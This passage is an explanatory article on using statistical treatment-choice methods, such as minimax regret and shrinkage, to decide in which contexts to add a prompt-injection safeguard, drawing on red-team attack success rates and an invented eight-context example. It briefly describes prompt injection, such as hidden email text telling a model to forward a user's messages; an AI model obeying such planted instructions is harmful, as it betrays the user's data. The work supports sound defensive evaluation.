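# Deciding where to deploy an AI model from sparse safety tests: shrinkage and minimax regret

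## Which contexts should get a model or safeguard

Red-teaming means attacking an AI model to learn how often it misbehaves. A tester writes a prompt, or hides an instruction in a web page that the model will read, and records whether the model misbehaves. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate. Developers use these rates to compare models, and can also use them to decide where a model should run and where it needs an extra safeguard, such as a filter on incoming text.

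That second decision can have a different answer in each context, meaning a setting in which people may use the model, such as a coding tool, a chat about medical questions, or a browser agent (a model that operates a web browser for its user). A safeguard that stops many attacks in a browser may stop few in a translation tool, where it still slows the product and blocks some harmless requests. So the developer needs a yes-or-no answer for each context, and has less evidence for each one. Eight hundred attacks are a reasonable number for testing one safeguard, but if the developer divides them evenly among eight contexts and runs half without the safeguard for comparison, each context has only 50 attacks with the safeguard and 50 without.

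Economists call this problem treatment choice. *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004) considers a planner who has the results of one randomised experiment and must choose treatments for people who differ in observable ways. *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice* (Ishihara and Kurisu, 2022) proposes a rule for the same planner that uses evidence from other groups when choosing each group's treatment, and illustrates it with data from an American job-training study. Replacing Ishihara and Kurisu's groups of people with contexts, and their social programmes with a safeguard, extends their work, and the extension holds only as far as their assumptions suit red-team data.

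### Two developers' decisions by context

Some developers already publish results in a form suited to such decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1 reports how well the model resists prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction inside content the model processes during a task. For example, an email might contain invisible text telling the model to forward the user's messages to a stranger. The card gives separate figures for coding, computer use (where the model operates a graphical desktop) and browsing, each with and without safeguards.

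| Surface | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Attack success without safeguards | Attack success with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 / 18 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 / 2 |
| Browser | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 / 0 |

The safeguards reduced attack success by about 7 percentage points in coding and under 3 in the browser, with no measurable reduction in computer use. A developer who required at least a 5-point reduction to justify using them would turn them on only for coding. Anthropic took a different approach and runs its injection probes, which scan incoming content for planted instructions, across many of its products.

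The rows also differ in their safeguards and attackers, not just the surface. The browser safeguards included a second filter, on the model's outgoing actions, that the other two tests lacked. For coding, the security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas the browser attacks came from earlier work against an older Claude model. A stronger version of the coding attacker raised the success rate to 56.87% without the probes and 12.80% with them, so the same safeguard on the same surface now cut the rate by 44 points. Any estimate of a safeguard's benefit in a context is therefore specific to the kind of attack tested.

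There is also less testing than the number of attempts suggests. The computer-use row is based on 2,800 attempts, but these cover only 14 scenarios, and two succeeded. Five succeeded against another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, a difference Anthropic treats as indistinguishable from noise. Automated attackers can easily make more attempts, but someone still has to build each new scenario.

Restrictions on a model's use can also vary by context, and the decision depends on how much harm a successful attack would do as well as how often attacks succeed. When Anthropic first tested an extension that lets Claude act inside the Chrome browser, its red-teamers ran 123 adversarial cases and succeeded in 23.6% of them before the company added mitigations (Willison 2025). The overall attack success rate later fell to under 0.08% in the company's internal testing, but Anthropic kept its restrictions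 on sites it describes as "sensitive, high-risk". On its current help page for the extension, Anthropic bars Claude from adult sites and known piracy sites and requires it to ask the user's permission before opening a financial site.

A context can be a group of users instead of a product, and some safeguards can apply only to that group. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI applies stricter limits on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods to people it believes to be under 18.

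### An example with eight contexts

In an invented example, a developer has built a safeguard against prompt injection and is considering adding it in eight contexts that get equal use. Testers launch 50 attacks in each context with the safeguard off and 50 with it on.

The safeguard delays responses, refuses some legitimate requests and uses computing power, so the developer judges it worthwhile only if it cuts attack success by at least 10 percentage points. A developer could calculate such a threshold by dividing the cost of running the safeguard, per attempted attack, by the damage from one successful attack. If the safeguard costs $50 per attempted attack and a successful attack does $500 of damage, the threshold is 10 percentage points.

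| Context | Successful attacks without safeguard (of 50) | Successful attacks with safeguard (of 50) | Cut in attack success (points) | Estimated net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support chat | 16 | 6 | 20 | +10 |
| Coding | 18 | 8 | 20 | +10 |
| Browser agent | 22 | 9 | 26 | +16 |
| Email agent | 15 | 6 | 18 | +8 |
| Document summaries | 12 | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| Spreadsheets | 13 | 7 | 12 | +2 |
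| Translation | 11 | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| Medical information | 13 | 4 | 18 | +8 |
| All eight | 120 of 400 | 56 of 400 | 16 | +6 |

The last column estimates the quantity that matters, the net benefit. Number the contexts k = 1 to K, with K = 8 here. Let $a_k$ be the true attack success rate in context k without the safeguard, $b_k$ the true rate with it, and c the break-even cut. The net benefit is then

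$$\theta_k = (a_k - b_k) - c .$$

The developer should deploy the safeguard in context k if $\theta_k$ is positive and not if it is negative. For the browser agent, the sample rates are 44% and 18%, so the estimate $\hat\theta_k$ is 44 − 18 − 10 = +16 points.

Ishihara and Kurisu define $\theta_k$ as the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people in group k. The two definitions agree if a failed attack scores 1, a successful one scores 0, and 0.10 is subtracted from the score of every attack made with the safeguard on, to account for the safeguard's drawbacks.

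Using a single break-even figure c for all eight contexts is a simplification. A hijacked medical chat can do more damage than a hijacked translation, so a developer accounting for this difference would set a lower c for the medical chat, then convert gains to a common unit such as dollars before comparing contexts. The method requires only that each $\theta_k$ measures gain on the same scale and equals zero at the point of indifference.

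### How noisy the estimates are

If the testers repeated the whole exercise with 50 fresh attacks on each side, they would get different counts. The standard error, written $\sigma_k$, is the standard deviation of $\hat\theta_k$ over such repetitions. For the difference between two independent success rates, each from n trials, it is

$$\sigma_k = \sqrt{\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n} + \frac{b_k(1-b_k)}{n}} .$$

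The cost c is a fixed number and adds no noise. The true rates are unknown, so the analyst has to put estimates in their place. Over all eight contexts, attackers succeeded 120 times in 400 without the safeguard and 56 times in 400 with it, which gives pooled rates of 30% and 14%. With n = 50,

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.14 \times 0.86}{50}} \approx 0.081,$$

or about 8.1 percentage points. Using each context's own rates instead gives standard errors between 7.3 points (medical information) and 8.9 (browser agent). Those differences are small and themselves rest on a handful of successes, so one common figure does little harm.

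A standard error of 8.1 points is large compared with the estimates. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which for translation gives a range from about −20 to +12. The safeguard could do more harm than good there, or it could help more than it does on average. Only the browser agent's interval lies entirely above zero, by less than a tenth of a point. The average of +6 is more precise, because averaging eight independent estimates divides the standard error by the square root of eight, to about 2.9 points. This puts the average roughly two standard errors above zero.

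Ishihara and Kurisu model each estimate as a draw from a normal distribution centred on the true $\theta_k$, independent of the other estimates, with a standard error that the analyst knows. They justify the normal distribution and the known standard error as a large-sample approximation, which is only rough with 50 attacks a side.

### Adding up gains and mistakes

Deciding about eight contexts together requires combining them into one total, with each context weighted by its traffic share $p_k$. The shares add up to 1. In the job-training setting, $p_k$ is the proportion of people who belong to group k. Software engineers use a similar concept called an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the inputs a system will receive in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large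 Language Models*, argue that assessments of language models need such a profile, because the same software can be much more or less reliable depending on what people do with it, and most benchmark scores don't account for this.

For a safeguard, the weight $p_k$ should be the share of attacks that occur in context k, because the example measures net benefit per attempted attack. This equals the share of use only if attackers strike every context at the same rate, and they may well prefer a browser agent with access to a bank account over a translator. The example assumes equal rates, which makes every $p_k$ one eighth.

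Let $\delta_k$ be 1 if the developer deploys the safeguard in context k and 0 if it does not, and let $\mu_{0,k}$ stand for how well things go there without it. Ishihara and Kurisu define welfare as

$$W(\theta,\delta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,(\theta_k\delta_k + \mu_{0,k}) .$$

If we knew the true net benefits, we would maximise this by deploying wherever $\theta_k$ is zero or more. We write this ideal choice as $\delta_k^*$. In each context it depends only on the sign of $\theta_k$, so the traffic shares affect only how much net benefit a mistake loses.

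A real developer has only test results and some rule for turning them into decisions. Write $\hat\delta_k$ for the rule's answer in context k. It varies with the luck of the tests, and its average over repeated tests, $E_\theta[\hat\delta_k]$, is the probability that the developer ends up deploying there. Regret is the expected welfare lost by following the rule instead of making the ideal choice. The terms $\mu_{0,k}$ appear in both and cancel, which leaves

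$$R(\theta,\hat\delta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\theta_k\left\{\delta_k^* - E_\theta[\hat\delta_k]\right\} .$$

Suppose first that $\theta_k$ is positive. The ideal choice is 1, and the term in braces is the probability of wrongly leaving the safeguard out. If $\theta_k$ is negative, the ideal choice is 0 and the braces hold minus the probability of wrongly deploying, which multiplied by a negative $\theta_k$ gives a positive loss. Either way, context k contributes its traffic share, times the size of its net benefit, times the probability of the wrong decision:

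$$R(\theta,\hat\delta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,|\theta_k| \times \Pr(\text{wrong decision in context } k) .$$

Errors therefore add little regret where little is at stake. If a context has a true net benefit of 0.2 points, a rule that makes the wrong choice half the time loses 0.1 points there on average, before weighting by traffic. If rules were scored by their number of correct decisions, that error would count as much as leaving a browser agent exposed.

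Suppose, for example, that the true net benefit is +6 points in all eight contexts and that the developer deploys wherever a context's own estimate is positive. An estimate centred on +6 with a standard error of 8.1 falls below zero about 23% of the time. Each context then has a 23% chance of missing out on 6 points, so the regret is 0.23 × 6, or about 1.4 points. The same rule would have a different regret if the true values were different, and the developer does not know the true values. Manski therefore used the minimax regret criterion, which prefers the rule with the smallest maximum regret over all the values the planner considers possible.

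### Different, or unlucky?

Two estimates in the table are negative, −2 for document summaries and −4 for translation. A developer who took the estimates at face value would deploy the safeguard in the other six contexts but not in these two.

Luck could easily have produced both negative estimates. If every context had the same true net benefit of +6, each would still have that 23% chance of a negative estimate. A round of tests over eight contexts would then produce 1.8 negative estimates on average, and 58% of rounds would produce at least two. This table therefore doesn't justify concluding that summaries and translation differ from the other contexts.

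However, summaries and translation also had the fewest successful attacks without the safeguard, 12 and 11, and a safeguard has less to prevent where attacks seldom succeed. Over all eight contexts, it stopped about 53% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If it had stopped the same share in these two, it would have cut their attack success rates by about 12.8 and 11.7 points, for net benefits of about +2.8 and +1.7. The low starting rates are therefore a reason to expect smaller benefits in these contexts, but still positive ones. For the true benefits to be negative, the safeguard would also have to stop a smaller share of those attacks there. The starting rates are not firm evidence either, because a chance run of failed attacks with the safeguard off would lower both the starting rate and the estimated benefit.

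Wrongly leaving the safeguard out of both contexts would lose twice as many points as wrongly keeping it in. If the estimates are exactly right, leaving it out raises the average gain from 6 points to 6.75, so keeping it in forgoes 0.75 points. If the true gain is instead 6 points in all eight contexts, leaving it out lowers the average from 6 points to 4.5, a loss of 1.5 points.

More testing would help only slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of trials. Cutting it from 8.1 points to about 2 would take 800 attacks on each side in each context, which raises the total from 800 to 12,800. Even then, an estimate of −2 would be only one standard error below zero.

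The developer does have evidence from the other contexts. The safeguard worked well in most of them, which is some reason to expect it to work in translation too, if translation resembles them. Manski studied when a planner can reasonably ignore such evidence. Splitting people into finer groups lets the treatment fit each group better but leaves less data on each, and Manski derived sample sizes above which the finer split is guaranteed to be better under minimax regret. With 50 attacks a side and no firm idea of how far translation can differ from the other contexts, the developer has to decide how much weight to give the other seven results.

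## Turning one context's test results into a decision

Considering spreadsheets without the other seven contexts, the safeguard's estimated net benefit is +2 points with a standard error of 8.1, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about −14 and +18. The developer still has to decide whether to add the safeguard. A developer who adds safeguards on weak evidence will sometimes add one whose net benefit is negative, but requiring stronger evidence means missing some that would help.

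### Four ways to decide

The most familiar rule is a significance test. The developer assumes that the safeguard has no net benefit, and adds it only if an estimate at least as high as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time when the true net benefit is zero. With normal errors, the estimate must exceed 1.645 standard errors, or 13.3 points. Only the browser agent passes, with an estimate of +16.

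Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, gives a medical example of the effect of requiring statistical significance. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors in China gave the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir to 99 patients with severe disease and standard care alone to 100 others. Within 28 days, 19 of the patients given the drugs had died, compared with 25 of the others. The 95% interval for the difference in death rates ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to 5.7 points higher. The researchers concluded that the drugs had shown no benefit, because neither this difference nor the one in recovery time was statistically significant. Manski replies that a clinician could reasonably have seen the same figures as suggestive evidence for the drugs. Requiring significance places the burden of proof on the new treatment,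 which is defensible when doctors know that standard care works well, but in early 2020 they did not know this.

The burden of proof could fall on either adding a safeguard or removing it. A developer who leaves the safeguard off by default would add it only to the browser agent. A developer who keeps it on unless a significant result counts against it would keep it in all eight contexts, since no estimate falls below −13.3. The theory of testing gives no reason to prefer either default and doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. It also requires more than the decision does, because people whose evidence fits several hypotheses can choose an action without accepting one hypothesis and rejecting the rest, as Manski argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026).

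Hypothesis tests are easier to defend when the person proposing the innovation has something to gain. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, imagines a company that pays for a trial, profits from approval and already knows whether its product works. If the regulator approves every product with a positive estimate, a slightly harmful product has a nearly 50% chance of approval, and companies will submit many of them. They stop when the chance of approval is lower than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval, so this ratio gives the significance level. Tetenov's (2017) lecture slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, put the ratio at 14.9% for a representative drug, with $119.2 million in late-stage trial costs and $802 million in profits. A developer that buys safeguards from outside vendors has a similar problem,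 but would need a much stricter level because automated attacks cost a vendor very little to run. The argument is weaker when a developer tests its own safeguard, unless the team that built it also runs the tests and gains from its adoption.

A second approach, maximin welfare, picks the rule with the best worst-case expected outcome. Suppose the developer knows the expected outcome without the safeguard and sets it to zero. Never adding the safeguard then guarantees zero. Any rule that sometimes adds it will do worse than zero for some negative value of the true benefit, so maximin never adds it, regardless of the test results. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that the statistician Leonard Savage called the criterion "ultrapessimistic". It suits a developer who has promised never to make a change that leaves users worse off on average, but that developer has no reason to run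 the tests.

The third approach requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the developer believed about θ before testing. The developer updates it with the data and picks the option with the higher expected welfare. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the updated mean is

$$\frac{s^2\,\hat\theta + \sigma^2 m}{s^2+\sigma^2},$$

which is positive when $\hat\theta > -m\,\sigma^2/s^2$. Suppose two engineers both set s at 5 points, but one expects a net benefit of +5 and the other −5. The optimist adds the safeguard wherever the estimate exceeds −13.1, which covers all eight contexts. The pessimist requires more than +13.1 and adds it only to the browser agent.

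If the developer has good records of how similar safeguards performed, this is the best of the four approaches, since it uses information that the others discard. Manski accepts it where the prior has a credible foundation. Without that foundation, the decision in seven of the eight contexts depends on which engineer's prior is used, and the results of the 800 attacks have very little effect.

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, needs no prior either. Unlike maximin, it measures losses against the best choice, so failing to deploy a safeguard worth 20 points counts as a loss of 20, and never deploying no longer looks safe. With one normally distributed estimate, the minimax-regret rule is to deploy if the estimate is positive.

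| Rule | Add the safeguard if the estimate exceeds | Contexts that get it |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided 5% test, default "off" | +13.3 | Browser agent |
| Maximin welfare | Never add it | None |
| Prior with mean +5 | −13.1 | All eight |
| Prior with mean −5 | +13.1 | Browser agent |
| Minimax regret | 0 | All but summaries and translation |

### The cost of following one noisy estimate

For a single context, regret is the chance of a wrong decision times the size of the net benefit. Manski prefers it to significance tests because it accounts for the size of a loss and treats wrongly deploying and wrongly not deploying alike. Regret is small when the net benefit is near zero, because little is at stake, and when it is far from zero, because the tests usually reveal its sign. The worst case therefore lies in between.

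To find it, let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A developer who deploys if $\hat\theta$ is positive chooses wrongly when the estimate falls on the other side of zero from θ. With normal errors that has probability Φ(−|θ|/σ), which gives

$$R(\theta) = |\theta|\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\theta|}{\sigma}\right).$$

Now write t for |θ|/σ, the size of the true benefit in standard errors. Regret becomes σ · tΦ(−t), and setting its derivative to zero gives

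$$\Phi(-t) = t\,\varphi(t),$$

where φ is the standard normal density. A numerical solution is t ≈ 0.752. At that point the developer chooses wrongly 22.6% of the time, and regret is 0.752 × 0.226, or about 0.17 standard errors.

With a standard error of 8.1 points, regret is largest when the true benefit is about +6.1 or −6.1 points, where it reaches about 1.4 points. The benefit of +6 in the earlier illustration was therefore almost the worst case. The table compares this rule with the 5% test for several positive benefits.

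| True net benefit (points) | Chance of wrongly holding back, deploy-if-positive | Regret, deploy-if-positive | Regret, 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 36% | 1.07 | 2.70 |
| 6 | 23% | 1.38 | 4.90 |
| 12 | 7% | 0.83 | 6.78 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 0.14 | 4.10 |

The test's maximum regret is about 0.84 standard errors, five times the 0.17 for choosing the option with the better result. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) reports that Manski and Aleksey Tetenov found the same ratio for a medical trial with 145 patients on each treatment. Maximum regret was 0.05 for a one-sided 5% test and 0.01 for choosing the treatment with more successes. The normal formulas reproduce both figures. With 145 patients on each treatment, the standard error of the difference is at most 5.9 percentage points, and multiplying it by 0.84 and 0.17 gives 4.9 and 1.0 percentage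 points.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, call a rule with small maximum regret uniformly near-optimal, because it is close to the best choice whatever the truth is. A developer can decide how many attacks to run by setting the largest regret it will tolerate and testing until 0.17σ falls below that level. For a limit of one percentage point, this takes 96 attacks on each side at the example's pooled success rates, or 145 to guarantee the limit for any success rates.

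Manski applies similar reasoning to a melanoma trial that enrolled 1,939 patients. Its designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which amounts to tolerating a regret of 0.85 points. Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret to that level.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far a point lost by deploying wrongly has counted the same as a point lost by holding back, but a developer may weigh them differently. For example, releasing a model that then causes harm can do lasting damage to trust, while a needless delay is easy to reverse. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, gives the two kinds of regret different weights.

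Let K be the weight on regret from wrongful deployment, with regret from wrongly holding back counted once. The developer deploys if the estimate exceeds a threshold T. In the normal case no other kind of rule can do better, as Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, explains in a review of this literature. If θ is positive, the developer wrongly holds back with probability Φ((T − θ)/σ). If θ is negative, it wrongly deploys with probability Φ((θ − T)/σ). A single function gives the worst case for both:

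$$\eta(a) = \max_{t \ge 0}\; t\,\Phi(a - t).$$

The worst regret from holding back is σ η(T/σ), and the worst from deploying is σ η(−T/σ). (The same function returns when a rule combines several contexts.) Raising the threshold increases the first and reduces the second. The larger of the two weighted losses is therefore smallest where they are equal:

$$K\,\eta(-T/\sigma) = \eta(T/\sigma).$$

If K = 1, the threshold is zero by symmetry, so the minimax regret rule is to deploy on a positive estimate. If K = 3, the threshold T is about 0.411σ, which is 3.3 points in the example. At T = 0.41σ, η(0.41) is 0.281 and η(−0.41) is 0.094, so their ratio is 2.99, just below the required 3.

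The calculation can also be reversed to find the weight a significance test implies. At a threshold of 1.645 standard errors, η is 0.837 on one side and 0.00818 on the other, so the implied weight is their ratio, 102. Tetenov obtained the same weight for a 5% test, and 970 for a 1% test.

| Weight on wrongful deployment | Threshold (points) | Equivalent one-sided test | Worst regret from deploying (points, unweighted) | Worst regret from holding back (points) |
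|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 34% | 0.76 | 2.28 |
| 102 | 13.3 | 5% | 0.07 | 6.78 |
| 970 | 18.8 | 1% | 0.01 | 10.24 |

Textbooks sometimes justify a 5% test with a much smaller weight of 19. Tetenov points out that this figure comes from penalising every error of a given kind equally, however small. Most wrongful deployments that pass a 5% test have true benefits just below zero, so little is lost. Once the size of the loss counts, justifying a 5% test takes a weight of 102 to 1. A developer who finds that excessive should not use a 5% test for this decision.

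Deploying a safeguard is usually more cautious than leaving it out. A developer who thinks that wrongly leaving users exposed is three times as bad as wrongly adding a filter would set K to one third, which moves the threshold to −3.3 points. Document summaries, at −2, would then get the safeguard, but translation, at −4, still would not. If the developer instead thought that wrongly adding the filter was three times as bad, K would be 3 and the threshold would be +3.3, so spreadsheets, at +2, would not get the safeguard either.

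The weight K is for cases where one point of loss matters more than another even after the developer has counted the costs and damage on both sides. It should not repeat what the net benefit already includes. For example, if an attack would do more damage in one context, that difference belongs in the break-even cut c.

### Objections to the criterion

Regret depends on what else the developer could have done, so a new option can change the choice between the old ones. Suppose a developer must choose outright between adding a filter and doing nothing, and doesn't know whether there will be many attackers or few. The filter gains 10 points if there are many and loses 6 if there are few, while doing nothing gains 0 either way. The maximum regret is 6 for the filter and 10 for doing nothing, so the developer adds the filter.

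A colleague then suggests removing an older filter instead, which would lose 8 points with many attackers and gain 5 with few. The best available choice with few attackers now gains 5 points, so the new filter's maximum regret rises to 11. The maximum regret of doing nothing stays at 10, and that of the colleague's plan is 18. The developer therefore switches from adding the new filter to doing nothing, even though the only change was the addition of an option it rejected.

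The statistician Herman Chernoff thought no reasonable criterion should behave this way. *Econometrics For Decision Making* replies that this behaviour does not lead to choosing a dominated rule, meaning one that another rule equals or beats for every possible truth and beats for at least one. That is a fair defence of the criterion, but someone could still add options to the list to steer the result. The developer can prevent this by listing, before the tests, only the options it could really carry out.

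Running more tests often belongs on that list. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) adds the option of a second round of data at a known cost and derives a rule with two thresholds. The developer decides at once if the first estimate falls outside the thresholds and collects more data if it falls between them. For spreadsheets, at +2, more testing may well be better than an immediate yes or no.

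A second objection to minimax regret is that it evaluates a rule by its average performance over repeated tests. As Opocher notes, it therefore does not guarantee anything about the recommendation from any one sample. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows that a decision maker may have good reason to abandon the rule after seeing the results.

Their main example, translated into red-teaming, has a safeguard that costs nothing. Testers run 1,000 attacks without it, of which 55% fail, and 100 with it, of which 99% fail. The exact minimax regret rule for yes-or-no outcomes is to subtract half the number of attempts from the number of failed attacks for each option, then choose the option with the higher result. That gives 550 − 500 = 50 without the safeguard and 99 − 50 = 49 with it. Under the rule, the safeguard therefore stays off, despite an observed gain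 of 44 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.

Lim and Park explain the result using the prior under which a Bayesian would make the same choices. Every such "least favourable" prior in this example puts all its probability on a true difference of about 2.3 points, in one direction or the other, which nobody would believe after observing a 44-point difference.

The example is extreme because the rule assumes that a fair coin flip assigns each attack to one side, and such flips would practically never split 1,100 attacks into 1,000 and 100. But Lim and Park also simulated 1,000 observations assigned by fair coin flips and found a non-negligible chance that the rule rejects a treatment that a 5% test would accept, particularly when success rates are close to 0 or 1. Attack success rates on well-defended models are often close to 0.

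Developers can avoid this by running the same number of attacks on each side, because the exact rule then reduces to comparing the two success rates. In the normal model used here, a developer who favored neither option before testing, meaning one with any prior symmetric around zero, would also deploy when the estimate is positive.

One of Lim and Park's remedies is to consider only the true values that are still plausible given the test results. For a yes-or-no choice, this gives the same answer. Within the 95% interval for translation, adding the safeguard could lose up to 20 points and leaving it out could lose up to 12. The developer therefore leaves it out, as it would whenever the estimate is negative and lies at the centre of its interval.

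The objection is harder to answer when evidence comes from elsewhere. In another of Lim and Park's examples, a planner has two studies, each with a standard error of 1. The true effect in the first may differ from the effect in the target population by up to 2, and in the second by up to 1. The estimated effect is 5 in the first study and −0.05 in the second. The minimax regret rule uses only the second study and rejects the policy. Yet the first study still indicates a benefit of about 1 after the planner subtracts 2 for the difference between populations and 1.96 for sampling error. A developer who borrows evidence between contexts should therefore check whether the rule's decision looks sensible given the actual results.

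The third objection comes from developers who care more about bad outcomes than averages. A developer who wants no breach in at least 99% of sessions, for example, would look at the first percentile of outcomes. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023, revised January 2026) study minimax regret for such objectives in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*. They prove that when outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and each side has a fixed number of tests, every rule has a maximum regret of 1, the worst possible, so by this criterion ignoring the data is as good as using it. If the developer already knows the relevant percentile without the safeguard, the rule that minimises maximum regret can even be one that ignores the data: never deploy if that percentile is above one half, and always deploy if it is below.

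This happens because a small change in a distribution can cause a large change in a percentile. If a session scores 1 when nothing goes wrong and 0 when there is a breach, the first percentile is 1 when 0.9% of sessions have breaches and 0 when 1.1% do. No realistic number of tests can reliably distinguish those rates, but they give the objective its highest and lowest possible values. Guggenberger and colleagues construct their worst cases from distributions like these.

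So the result is a reason not to combine minimax regret with a percentile target, and it leaves the rule for average net benefit intact. A developer worried about rare disasters can give them a larger loss on the welfare scale, where an extra breach always counts but never changes everything at once. If the worry is about unlucky test results, *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) averages the square of regret, so that one large loss counts for more than several small ones. The data still matter under this criterion, but the best rule becomes gradual. In the normal case, as Opocher reports it, the share of sessions that get the safeguard is

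$$\frac{e^{2.46\,\hat\theta/\sigma}}{1+e^{2.46\,\hat\theta/\sigma}}.$$

That puts the model in about 65% of spreadsheet sessions, 23% of translation sessions and 99% of browser sessions. Software can randomise like this fairly easily, and being able to do so matters more when tests do not represent deployment.

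## Separate, pooled and shrunken estimates

The separate rule, which economists call conditional empirical success, applies the single-context minimax-regret rule to each of the eight contexts, using only that context's data. It adds the safeguard everywhere except in document summaries (−2 points) and translation (−4 points).

The pooled rule makes one decision for all contexts, based on the sign of the average estimate. The average here is +6, so the safeguard is used everywhere, including the two contexts where it seemed to do more harm than good.

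Ishihara and Kurisu treat these two rules as the ends of a range. Under their shrinkage rule, the developer deploys in context k if

$$w\,\hat\theta_k + (1-w)\,\bar{\hat\theta} \ge 0 ,$$

where $\bar{\hat\theta}$ is the average estimate and the weight w, between 0 and 1, is the share of the context's own estimate in the mix. A weight of 1 gives the separate rule and a weight of 0 the pooled rule. Anything in between pulls each estimate part of the way toward the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Ishihara and Kurisu let the weight differ between contexts, but one common weight is enough while all the standard errors are equal.

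| Context | Separate (w = 1) | Halfway (w = 0.5) | Pooled (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support chat | +10 | +8 | +6 |
| Coding | +10 | +8 | +6 |
| Browser agent | +16 | +11 | +6 |
| Email agent | +8 | +7 | +6 |
| Document summaries | −2 | +2 | +6 |
| Spreadsheets | +2 | +4 | +6 |
| Translation | −4 | +1 | +6 |
| Medical information | +8 | +7 | +6 |

Rearranging the rule shows what the other contexts contribute. For any w above 0, the developer deploys if

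$$\hat\theta_k \ge -\frac{1-w}{w}\,\bar{\hat\theta} ,$$

so good results elsewhere lower the bar that a context's own estimate has to clear. At a weight of one half the bar is −6 points. Summaries get the safeguard at any weight up to 0.75, and translation at any weight up to 0.6. The developer therefore doesn't need to know the weight precisely, only where it lies relative to those two figures.

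### When pooling limits regret

Manski derives his sample sizes for splitting people into finer groups from an upper bound on regret. Opocher explains that this bound has two parts, the loss from treating different groups alike and the loss from sampling error, and that more data can reduce only the second.

The pooled rule can do very badly on the first part. Suppose that in four contexts every attack succeeds without the safeguard and none with it, and that the other four are the exact reverse. Any single decision for all eight then loses 100 points in half of them, or 50 on average. The separate rule has no such loss. With n attacks on each side in every context, and leaving aside the safeguard's fixed cost, its regret from sampling error is at most

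$$\frac{e^{-1/2}}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}} ,$$

which is 6.1 points for n = 50. Manski's condition for preferring the finer groups is that this figure be smaller than the 50 points. It holds here with a single attack on each side, where the bound is 43 points.

The 50-point loss occurs only if a safeguard makes every attack succeed in half the contexts, which nobody expects of an injection filter. Manski's result allows for that case because it doesn't restrict how the contexts relate to one another, so following it as advice would mean practically never pooling.

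A 2009 paper by the economist Jörg Stoye, which Opocher also reviews, replaced Manski's bounds with exact minimax-regret rules. Without restrictions linking the groups, each group becomes a separate problem, and pooling is never optimal. If any combination of true benefits is possible, good results in coding don't help rule out the worst case in translation.

This has a strange consequence for untested contexts. Suppose the developer adds a calendar tool as a ninth context and has run no attacks on it. The minimax-regret rule is to toss a coin to decide whether to add the safeguard there, even if it has worked perfectly in the other eight. If the developer already knows that 70% of attacks on the calendar fail without the safeguard, the rule is to add the safeguard with probability 30%, again regardless of the other results and ignoring its cost. The same thing happens if the developer treats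 each website or language as a separate context, since most of them will have no trials.

Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, calls this result "pathological" and studies the case where the groups can differ only by a limited amount. The pooled rule achieves minimax regret if the limit is tight enough, and the separate rule does if it is loose enough.

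The example shows why both can be right. The separate rule's regret is largest, at about 1.4 points, when the true benefit is about 6.1 points in every context. Limiting how much the benefits can differ doesn't exclude this case, because all eight are equal. If all eight benefits must be equal, the pooled rule's largest regret is only about 0.5 points, because the average has a standard error of 2.9 points instead of 8.1. But if benefits can lie 20 points from their average, four contexts could be at +20 and four at −20. The average would then be zero, so the pooled rule would be equally likely to deploy everywhere or nowhere, with a regret of 10 points either way.

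Stoye's limit applies separately to outcomes with and without the treatment. For the safeguard, it would cap how much attack success rates can differ between contexts with the safeguard off, and again with it on. Ishihara and Kurisu limit the net benefit, so that no context's true benefit can be further than κ, the variation limit, from the average over contexts. This suits red-team data better because a browser agent may be much easier to attack than a translator while the safeguard helps both by a similar amount.

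According to Ishihara and Kurisu, nobody knows the exact minimax-regret rule for intermediate limits. This gap matters because a developer choosing safeguards will usually believe that contexts differ, but only by a limited amount.

### The James–Stein estimator

Statisticians had studied partial pooling long before this, for a different purpose. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein considered how to estimate several averages at once with the smallest total squared error, which is the sum of the squared distances between the estimates and the true values. They showed that, whatever the true values are, shrinking the estimates gives a smaller expected total than the obvious method of using each average's own estimate.

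Their original version shrinks toward a fixed point. The version that shrinks toward the average, for K contexts with the same standard error σ, uses the weight

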